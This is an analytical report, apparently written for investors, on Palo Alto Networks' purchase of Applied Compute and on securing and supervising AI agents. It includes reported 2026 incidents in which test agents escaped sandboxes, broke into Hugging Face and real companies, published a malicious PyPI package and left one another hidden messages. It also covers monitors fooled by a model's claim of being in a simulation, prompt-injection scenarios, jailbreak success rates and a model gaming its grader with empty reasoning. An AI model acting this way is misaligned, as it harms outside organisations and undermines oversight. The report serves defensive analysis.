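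Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards on purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee says the computing needed to do this to a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. Attackers can then use the model against any company, including one that uses only closed models.

### Can private data leak from a tuned model?

Models can memorise parts of their training data, especially text that appears many times, and people who query a model can sometimes recover those parts. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, some containing people's names and contact details. Such leaks are more harmful when a company trains a model on its own records, because that data was never public.

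A tuned model also doesn't apply the permissions that protected the original records. If a company trains a model on personnel files and makes it available to all staff, an employee may be able to get a colleague's salary out of it. The safest approach is to leave such facts out of the training data and have the model look them up using the permissions of the person asking. The company also needs to protect the tuned weights, including small adapters, as carefully as the records it trained them on.

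Differential privacy, a more formal defence, limits how far any one record can change the weights and adds random noise during training. This makes it hard to tell whether a given record was in the data. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the method gives less protection to a secret that appears in many records.

Neither measure helps if the agent itself sends data out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent leak stored data through its software tools.

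### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection, which Prisma AIRS tries to block, affects every kind of model and can be hidden in any email, web page or file an agent reads. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 frontier models. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer.

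Filtering the text that agents read offers limited protection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that poisoned passages were more fluent than ordinary users' posts, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would keep the attacks and discard honest posts. Asking another model to screen each post would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. Companies can also watch agents as they work. Limiting what an agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve payments, is more dependable. An attacker may still be able to exploit the actions the agent is allowed to take, such as sending an email.

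In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

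Newer Chinese models have done better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that 31 publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop such work either. If an intruder hijacked an agent running on one of these models inside a company's network, the model might offer little resistance.

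In the hijacking and refusal tests, CAISI ran the closed models with the filters their providers add, and ran GLM-5.2 without any. This was fair because it matches what a customer gets from each, but a company could narrow the gap by adding its own filters to GLM-5.2. CAISI did not search for hidden triggers in this assessment.

CAISI's results on Chinese models need some caution because it is part of the US Commerce Department, and its 2025 announcement quoted the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance in AI. The later assessment is more convincing because CAISI reported GLM-5.2's strengths.

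### What changes with a closed model?

Renting a closed model removes some of these risks and hands others to the provider:

| Risk | Open-weight model on the company's own servers | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in a model file | The company must check | The customer downloads no model file |
| Hidden trigger | The company can search, with limited tools | Only the provider can search |
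| Poisoned post-training data | The company must check | Still the customer's problem if it tunes the model |
| Weakened safeguards | The company must test and repair | The provider may add filters |
| Company text reaching outsiders | Avoidable | The provider receives the text |
| Changed or withdrawn model | The company decides when to change | The provider decides |

Paying a host to run an open-weight model falls between the two, because the host receives the company's text but the company can move the same weights elsewhere. The location of the servers also matters. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, and runs them on servers in the United States. This does not change behaviour already in the weights, but according to IANS, the House committees accept that it substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly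 to China.

A closed provider can fix a weakness for all its customers at once, while a company that runs its own copy of an open model stays exposed until it installs new weights or adds a filter. But the closed provider may withdraw a model, as happened with Fable 5 in June, or change it in a way that breaks a customer's agent, and the customer can't inspect the new version to find out what changed.

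A company with a small security staff is probably safer with a good closed provider, if it is allowed to send its data there. The case for open weights is strongest for a company that has the staff to do the security checks and either can't send its data outside or needs to examine the model.

### Who is responsible for an altered model?

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. These duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models have extra safety duties. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for models released under free and open-source licences.

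A company that modifies a model can become a provider too, with duties that generally cover only the modification. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't know or estimate that figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount.

Hardly any business customer will reach that threshold. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more, far more than a post-training project with a few thousand tasks would use.

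The threshold is based on the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its danger. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars to remove a model's safeguards would fall far below it. The Act partly makes up for this with separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for one of these uses takes on the provider's duties for that system, however little training it did.

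The original developer is unlikely to pay if an altered model causes harm. Common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide no warranty, and DoorDash and Airbnb told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. In practice, the company that uses a tuned model and whoever trained it under contract are therefore responsible for its safeguards. A customer's contract with Applied Compute should state who tests the safeguards after each round of training and who pays if they fail.

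The U.S. House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley. If they succeed, companies would have to trace the models inside their products and replace some of them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said most of the others would be easier to replace.

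### Is a mix of models harder to secure?

For most companies, a mix of open-weight and closed models is harder to secure than either kind alone, because they have to check downloads, weights and training data for the open-weight models and also manage contracts, data rules and unannounced changes for the closed ones. A router that chooses between the models adds another risk, since one wrong rule could send confidential records to an outside provider.

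Using several models also lets an attacker choose which one to target. Suppose hidden instructions succeed 2% of the time against an agent running a closed model and 10% of the time against one running an open-weight model. If each agent reads half of the company's documents, the average success rate is 6%, but an attacker who can choose which agent reads the document will succeed 10% of the time. In the hijacking contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, so an attacker may not need a separate attack for each model.

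A mix can still be safer than a single model if the company divides the work based on security. It can process patient records with an open-weight model in its own building and run agents that read the open web on whichever model best resists hijacking. A company that routes requests by price alone gets few of these benefits, because the cheapest model may be the easiest to hijack.

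## Does a security company have to train models in order to supervise them?

Arora's second reason for the purchase is that a security company must train AI models to supervise them well. If he is wrong, Palo Alto Networks could build good supervisory models without owning a business that trains models for customers.

### How Arora's argument works

Arora set out his reasoning in answers to two analysts on Palo Alto Networks' *Fiscal First Quarter 2027 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). An application here means a model together with its tools, data and instructions. The argument has four steps:

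1. Agents behave in ways nobody foresaw, so fixed rules can't cover everything they might do. Stopping them takes a model that can interpret their actions.
2. An outsider can't tell whether an agent is misbehaving, because the outsider doesn't know how the application should behave.
3. The team that trained the application does know.
4. The same team should therefore train a supervisory model along with the application.

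Arora called it "insane" to expect a security product to interpret and stop an AI system that its maker can't see into.

The first step of the argument supports training a supervisory model. Only the later steps support training the customer's own model as well, which is the service Applied Compute sells. A security company could accept the first step and reject the rest.

### The agent incidents of 2026

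Arora named only the Hugging Face incident, though Alspach reports that he also drew on other cases of rogue agents disclosed during the year.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got online by exploiting an unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's production workers and download four private code repositories. The agents also left one another messages in folder names.

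Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it recognised the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

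These incidents support Arora's first step, since the agents did things their developers had not planned for. But they count against his third, because OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, held all the training records, and still didn't foresee what happened. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A team that trains a model knows what it rewarded, but not everything the model learned from those rewards.

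The incidents are also a poor guide to how often ordinary business agents misbehave, because the developers had told these models to attack something. In early experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

### What can a supervisory model see?

A supervisory model can draw on four kinds of evidence:

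| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness | Available for a rented closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The request and the final answer | Harm may happen in between | Yes |
| Tool calls | The agent's commands and their results | A harmful command can look routine | Yes, if the customer runs the tools |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes while working out what to do | It may be incomplete or misleading | Often only as a summary |
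| Internal activity | The numbers the model computes as it processes text | It is hard to interpret | No |

A company that has a model's weights can use all four, whether or not it trained the model.

A monitor doesn't always work better with more evidence. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

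The monitor flagged the internal research model's reasoning, but nothing in its tool calls or their results. It would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, but that would cost about twice as much and produce more false alarms.

### How does a company train a supervisory model?

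The company starts with records of its agents' work and labels each action as acceptable or harmful. Harmful actions are rare, so the team has to create more examples, for instance by telling an agent to misbehave in a sandbox. It then fine-tunes a model to estimate the probability p that an action is harmful, lowering this loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for an acceptable one. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss, as they do in fine-tuning on correct answers.

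An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activity of the model it watches. It takes the list of numbers h that the model computes at some point in the text, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the watched model has to compute h anyway. But a probe fits one particular model, so the company has to retest it, and perhaps retrain it, whenever that model's weights change. A team that retrains the model and the probe together has an advantage here.

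The company also has to choose how high a score should trigger an alarm. If half of the training examples were harmful, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an action is harmful. In real use, perhaps one action in 100,000 is harmful, so the same score means odds of roughly 1 to 1,000. The company should therefore set the threshold using ordinary traffic, not the balanced training set.

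To prevent harm, the supervisory model has to act before the agent does. The agent proposes a tool call, the software around it holds the call, and the supervisory model scores it. The software lets the call go ahead if the score is low, and otherwise blocks it or sends it to a person.

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works much like this. It checks every action except those the user has already allowed by rule. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else, and after three blocks in a row it asks the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review, which checks only the tool calls that need extra permissions. Both products save money by leaving routine actions unchecked.

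Other monitors read the records after the agent has acted. They can take longer over each case, but they can only limit the damage.

### Why would most alarms be false?

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The supervisory model detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The daily alarms are:

- Real: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

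Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, with h harmful actions, n harmless ones, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are real = hd / (hd + nf)

The effect of a false alarm depends on how the company responds. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. If a thousand false alarms a day took 30 minutes each, they would take 500 hours of work, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. Blocking the actions automatically would take less staff time but would interrupt useful work. An agent taking 200 harmless actions would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block.

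Lowering the false-alarm rate improves the alarms far more than raising detection:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Giving the monitor information about the application could produce gains of this kind. For example, an online shop's agent might delete hundreds of old customer accounts every night to comply with a privacy rule. A general monitor may flag every deletion, but one given information about the nightly job would not. If jobs like this caused 90% of the false alarms, accounting for them would move the company from the first row of the table to the third. Information about the application could also improve detection. A $400 refund might look normal to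 a general monitor, but one given the shop's price list could flag it if the shop sells nothing for more than $50.

So Arora is right that a supervisor needs to know how an application should behave. But both of these facts are about the shop, and its manager could write them down for a supervisor who had never trained the model.

Knowledge of the application can also make a monitor worse, because a supervisory model that learns what is normal for an application may ignore attacks that look normal. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests this was because the attack looked like a normal hacking exercise, and auto mode has instructions not to block intended exercise work.

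### How well do monitors work?

Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its first three incidents. The cyber classifiers, which normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking, scored the model's turns, while the other two monitors scored its actions:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | over 40% flagged | over 40% flagged | over 40% flagged |
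| Auto mode | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Monitor run afterwards | about 1% flagged | about 50% flagged | caught, through the written reasoning |

The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, since a single flag is enough to end a session. But they also flagged many earlier turns, when the models had not yet reached the internet and were still doing the exercise as intended. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of its hacking tests because they flag so much. That is not a problem for a company whose agents never need to hack anything, but it would stop a security company's own testing agents from working.

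Auto mode's results depend partly on what the agent does after being blocked. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates on ordinary work for these tests, so the tests don't show how many false alarms a business would have to handle. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, built to stop models from escaping their sandboxes, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both results are encouraging, but each company was looking for behaviour it already knew about.

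In January 2025, Anthropic reported that with classifiers screening conversations, 4.4% of 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information succeeded, down from 86%. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. A version published in January 2026 screened all traffic with classifiers that need little computing and passed only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computing needed by a classifier that examined every exchange in full.

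A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would still mean 500 false alarms in a million actions. Agents may also be harder to monitor than conversations, because whether a command is harmful often depends on who owns the machine it runs on.

In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues found that probes detected high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, with roughly a millionth of the computing. The same year, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained probes to detect deceptive answers from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. At that rate, a million harmless actions would set off 10,000 false alarms. The researchers concluded that the probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

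Apollo Research could read Llama's internal activity without having trained the model, because Meta had published the weights. A security company could therefore build the same kind of probe for any open-weight model its customers use.

Anthropic has full access to its own models, but studying their internal activity helped it only to a limited extent in explaining the Mythos 5 incident. It found weak evidence that some of the model's statements might be inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified. Training a model and holding its weights is evidently not enough to make its internal activity easy to interpret.

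Cost also limits the choice of monitor. Arora told analysts that security inspection might take 2% to 5% of what customers spend on tokens. A large model that read everything an agent read would probably cost more than that, so the monitor would have to be small, check only some actions, or work in stages.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records for further incidents in stages. The first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. The first scan required no knowledge of how any of the models had been trained.

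### Can an outsider supervise a model it did not train?

Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and links between several alerts revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had already taken credentials and moved through several internal systems.

Other outsiders did worse. By the time Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's automatic checks took about an hour to remove Mythos 5's malicious package, and by then the 15 systems had run it.

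Two other security companies argue that established methods are still the best defence. Ross McKerchar of Sophos described the Hugging Face breach as mainly a failure of containment and drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Elastic says its existing detection rules look for the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. Both companies sell products that use established methods, so they have reason to play down the need for something new.

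OpenAI's experience gives them some support. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an ordinary security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A better monitor might have produced a clearer alarm, but the existing tool gave OpenAI a chance to act.

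#### Permissions

Permissions limit what an agent can do even if nobody understands how it works. An agent without access to the payment system can't pay anyone, however it reasons. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Login details shared across many tasks also made the package service easier to misuse. Permissions should come first because they are cheap and predictable, but a company still needs a way to notice when they fail. Palo Alto Networks already sells identity controls that can revoke an agent's access, including for agents it did not train.

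#### Written specifications

A written specification could supply much of the knowledge that Arora says outsiders lack. In Anthropic's exercises, the models were never told which systems they were allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business made almost no difference. Adding a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

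Anthropic ran this test on the agent, not on a monitor, but the missing information was a simple fact about what was permitted. A filter with a list of permitted addresses could have stopped the attack without AI.

Specifications are incomplete because people can't write down everything they know, as DoorDash's experts found with menus. A supervisory model trained on examples labelled by such experts could learn what a specification leaves out. This is a good reason to train one, but the customer's staff produce the labels and can give them to any supplier.

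#### Training records

The team that trained a model does have its training records, which outsiders usually lack. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed these records and found that cheating and attempts to break into the surrounding systems had both become more common during the training runs that led to the main model involved. In May, agents in training had already begun leaving messages for one another. A team that noticed these habits could have trained a supervisory model to look for them.

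Sharing the records would give outsiders much of the same advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate their incidents. Arora told analysts that OpenAI had given four companies early access to its models so that they could report misbehaviour. Those companies did not train the models either, so his example shows the value of access more than of training.

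Arora could reply that arranging access takes time, and the model may have changed by the time the outsiders finish. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, and a company that retrains weekly would go through eight versions in that time. A team that trains both models can update the supervisory model with each version and test the two together. This is an advantage for customers who retrain often, and probably the best argument for having one supplier do both jobs.

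Security companies also have good reason to run their own models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But Hugging Face switched during an emergency and used a ready-made model, so the episode supports running open-weight models more than it supports training them.

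### Should the same team build both models?

A team that builds both the agent and the supervisory model may make the same mistake in each. If it never imagines that someone could hide instructions in an invoice, it will leave such invoices out of both models' training data. If both models are trained on the same poisoned data, they may also share a backdoor.

Shared mistakes also reduce the value of adding a second monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. If m is that miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same action is:

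m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With 10 harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year, the company would miss:

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Harmful actions missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 96 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% | about 183 |

Even a moderate correlation wipes out about half of what the second monitor would have added.

Mythos 5 and the Opus 4.8 monitor that accepted its reasoning may share a blind spot, since Anthropic trained both. But the test included no monitor from another developer, and such a monitor might have accepted the same reasoning.

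OpenAI concluded that companies need several overlapping security controls that don't depend on one another. Arora similarly told investors in his prepared remarks that trusting language models will require being able to "independently verify, explain and audit" how companies use them. It is hard to see how a supervisory model would count as independent if it came from the same team as the model it supervises.

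A single supplier can reduce the problem by giving the two jobs to separate teams, starting from different base models and hiring outsiders to attack the result. But the more it separates the teams, the less the supervisory team benefits from the supplier's experience of training the first model, unless the supplier shares the training records and keeps everything else separate.

#### Who checks the supplier?

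Palo Alto Networks would also be judging its own work. Arora expects customers to pay both for training a model and for securing it. If the supervisory model often blocked the model it monitored, customers might ask why they had paid for a bad model. The company could make both products look better by raising the threshold for alarms, and customers can't easily tell whether few alarms mean that the model behaves well or that the monitor misses problems.

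Anthropic's two accounts of its incidents show that a developer's first judgement of its own models can be too lenient. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they wrote. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it later published the correction itself. Anthropic had also found the incidents itself, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had known about them, so a developer with a conflict of interest can still be a useful supervisor.

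Customers can protect themselves by keeping a test set of harmful actions that the supplier never sees. The set can be small. A supervisory model that detects 95% of harmful actions has less than a 5% chance of catching all the actions in a set of 60, so a perfect score is good evidence that its true detection rate is above 95%, at least for actions like those in the set. Customers also have to test the model on a large sample of ordinary work, because a model that flagged everything would pass the first test.

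### What does the argument mean for closed models?

Palo Alto Networks lacks the internal access needed to train Claude, GPT or Gemini. If a supervisor has to train the model it watches, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can supervise these models well. But Arora also says that every company will run both closed and open models, and that all of them will need protection.

Arora told analysts that companies have not worked out how to secure coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. He called controlling these agents the first use for Prisma AIRS, his company's existing AI security product. But Claude Code and Codex normally run on closed models that Palo Alto Networks did not help train, so on a strict reading of his argument, Prisma AIRS can't control them well.

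The evidence better fits a less strict reading, that a security company can train a supervisory model for the customer's application, whichever model the application uses. An insurer whose claims agent runs on Claude could supply records of the agent's tool calls, have its claims staff label them, and pay Palo Alto Networks to train a supervisory model on the labeled records. That model would learn which payments and data requests are normal for the insurer without access to Claude's weights.

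The supervisory model would not see Claude's internal activity and might get only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic's tests suggest that this matters less than it seems, since one monitor did far better on the Mythos 5 incident without the reasoning. A bigger problem is that the provider can change Claude, and the supervisory model would still be tuned to its old behavior. The insurer would have to repeat its tests after every change.

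The arrangement also gives the insurer more independent supervision than buying everything from one supplier would. Anthropic would run its own safeguards on Claude, and Palo Alto Networks would monitor the agent from outside, so the two layers of supervision would come from companies with different training data and commercial interests. A customer that got both its open-weight model and its supervisory model from Palo Alto Networks would have to hire another company to get the same independence.

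If outside supervision works well enough for closed models, it should work at least as well for open-weight models that someone else has trained, because their weights are also available. Customers could then buy supervision from Palo Alto Networks and training from one of its competitors. If outside supervision doesn't work well enough, the company will have trouble protecting the closed models that its customers are also expected to run.

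## What would the research team do inside Palo Alto Networks?

Palo Alto Networks could use people who know how to train models, even if a security company can supervise models it didn't train. Arora told analysts that Applied Compute's team would greatly improve his company's AI abilities, and said, "If we do nothing else, that's a win." The size of the benefit depends on whether models trained for security work perform better or cost less than the general models the company already rents.

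### What has the company announced?

On the November call, Palo Alto Networks said it would use Applied Compute to improve the AI in its own security products and to train and run open-weight models for customers. Alspach also reports that the researchers will work on the security products. Patil's title of co-chief AI officer implies that he will share the post.

Arora said his company was already training models for more than 35 specialised uses. He did not list them, but they probably include jobs the company's products already do, such as sorting alerts, investigating break-ins and detecting prompt injection. Applied Compute's researchers can't join until the deal closes, in February 2027 at the earliest, so the company must have started this work with other staff or outside help.

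Another candidate is writing virtual patches, which block attempts to exploit a software flaw until the customer can install the real fix. Klarich told analysts that the company had thousands of them and expected tens of thousands by the end of 2026. The task should suit reinforcement learning, because a grader could run the attack against a patched system and check that it fails while ordinary traffic still gets through.

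Arora expects to have 100 AI researchers by the end of the year. If all of them worked on the 35 uses, each use would get about three people. But some will have to work on customers' models, and others on the supervisory models that Arora wants to sell. The company has also set Applied Compute a large revenue target, so paying customers will probably take priority. The team could manage by training a few shared base models and giving each product its own adapter.

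### Why buy the team?

Palo Alto Networks ranked Applied Compute first of nine providers when it was looking for a training partner, not a company to buy. Arora did not name the other eight or describe the tests, so the ranking explains the company's choice but is weak evidence that Applied Compute is the best in the market.

Hiring researchers one at a time would have been slower. Arora said there wasn't enough AI skill "at frontier lab level", and a security company has to compete with the labs for it. A team that already works together also brings its own training software. But Arora described Applied Compute as a team of 100 people, which puts the price at about $45 million each. At that price, the purchase makes sense only if Palo Alto Networks wants the business as well as the staff.

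Palo Alto Networks already licenses models from other companies. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that Google's Gemini models would power the AI agents in its products, including agents that look for weaknesses in cloud applications and fix network bottlenecks. A newer service from Unit 42, the company's threat research and incident response team, selects among Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber and open-weight models for each security scan, according to Telecompaper's *Palo Alto debuts agentic offensive platform with access to Claude Mythos*.

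The Unit 42 service uses the mix of open and closed models that Arora predicts, and his company built it without owning a training business. Licensing also gives the company each new frontier model without training costs. But the developers restrict access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Cyber and could withdraw it.

The company could also have become an ordinary customer of Applied Compute, as DoorDash and Cognition did. It would have kept the weights of its trained models and learned from a few projects whether such models were worth the money. But a competitor might have bought Applied Compute, or the startup might have put other customers first. Partnering looks like the better way for Palo Alto Networks to improve its own products. Buying makes more sense if the company wants to sell training to others, which Arora clearly does.

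### Will the researchers stay?

A company that buys a research team can lose much of what it paid for if a few people leave. Applied Compute's three founders left OpenAI to start their own company, and their skills are in demand at every frontier lab. Suppose each founder has a 15% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. The chance that all three stay for three years is then 0.85⁹, or about 23%. In practice, founders often leave together, which raises both the chance that all three stay and the chance that all three leave at once.

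The usual remedy is to pay part of the price in shares that staff receive only if they stay for several years. An all-stock deal makes this easy, but the executives announced no such terms on the call. A senior title may help too. When Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, it made that company's chief executive, Ian Swanson, vice-president of product for Prisma AIRS, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*. Patil's title is more senior and covers more than one product.

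The researchers may also care about what they work on. At Applied Compute they train models for menus, code and legal work. At Palo Alto Networks, much of their work could be on sorting security alerts, which some of them may find less interesting. Letting the team keep its outside customers may therefore help retain the researchers as well as bring in revenue.

### What does Prisma AIRS do?

Prisma AIRS is the product most likely to use the team's models. Arora divided it into five parts:

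- Discovery finds the models and agents a company has.
- Risk assessment checks them for weaknesses, partly by attacking them.
- Protection inspects prompts and blocks attacks and data leaks.
- Governance enforces rules about what agents may do.
- Observability keeps a record of prompts and responses.

Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced in May that it was connecting two of these functions, model scanning and simulated attacks, to Nutanix's software for running AI. The aim is to catch backdoors and compromised software components before a model goes into use.

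Prisma AIRS has nearly $170 million in ARR from more than 1,000 customers, an average of less than $170,000 each. The typical customer probably pays much less, because a few contracts are very large. One consulting firm signed a $46 million deal for several products, including the largest Prisma AIRS order so far. Five quarters after launch, only about one in 70 of Palo Alto Networks' customers has bought Prisma AIRS, so it has plenty of room to grow. None of these figures measures how well the product stops attacks.

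Arora said finding AI models in a company is easy and "kind of deterministic", meaning fixed rules can do it. He wants trained models for the harder job of judging agents' unfamiliar actions.

### How would the company's products handle one request?

Palo Alto Networks bought many of the other parts it needs. Protect AI provided model scanning and simulated attacks, and Portkey provided an AI gateway. The CyberArk purchase, completed on 11 February 2026, added an identity business, now called Idira, that controls what people and agents may log in to. Chronosphere monitors the health of cloud systems. Console lets staff describe a task in plain language and have agents carry it out. Arora told Pulse 2.0 that Console would give his platform "the arms and legs" to act.

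Imagine that a manufacturer uses an agent to process invoices. An attacker emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent is allowed to update suppliers' records, so its permissions alone won't stop the attack. The manufacturer has already scanned the agent's model for hostile code. The request might then go through these steps:

| Step | Product | What a trained model could add |
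|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in | Idira | Very little, since fixed rules work well |
| The agent sends the invoice to its model | AI gateway and Prisma AIRS | Better detection of hidden instructions |
| The model proposes new bank details | Prisma AIRS | A judgement on whether the change is normal |
| Software records each step | Chronosphere | Little for recording, more for noticing odd patterns |
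| Staff investigate the alert | Cortex, the security operations platform | A summary of the evidence and a likely cause |
| A workflow freezes payments to the supplier | Console | Help with cases that no written procedure covers |

The company has announced one of these links, between Idira's identity service for agents and the Prisma AIRS gateway. The other links are guesses about how the products would fit together.

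In this example, a trained model would help most with judging the new bank details and investigating the alert. Judging the bank details has to be fast because the agent waits for the result, and it is the same kind of decision every time. Investigating the alert can take several minutes but may need evidence from many systems and careful reasoning. A small specialised model could be very good at judging bank details but poor at investigating alerts.

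Palo Alto Networks has had some success selling the products of companies it acquires. In the latest quarter, more than 100 of its existing customers bought from Idira for the first time. But CyberArk already had finished products to sell, whereas Applied Compute's researchers would have to change products that other teams own. Those teams are still absorbing several other acquisitions. When Palo Alto Networks completed the Chronosphere deal, it listed disruption of management time among the risks. This is standard legal wording, but the risk grows with each acquisition.

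### Do models trained for security beat general ones?

Cisco, which competes with Palo Alto Networks in network security, has published the most detailed results. Its first security model, Foundation-Sec-8B, matched the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on certain security tasks, according to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). A version trained to reason step by step followed in January 2026.

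*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the newer model. Cisco had already trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 8 billion tokens of security text. The team fine-tuned it on about two million examples generated with Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used GRPO with five attempts at each task. At first the grader checked little more than the final answer, and the model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning, so the team had to add a penalty for this. The fault would be serious in a security product, because staff need to check how a model reached its verdict.

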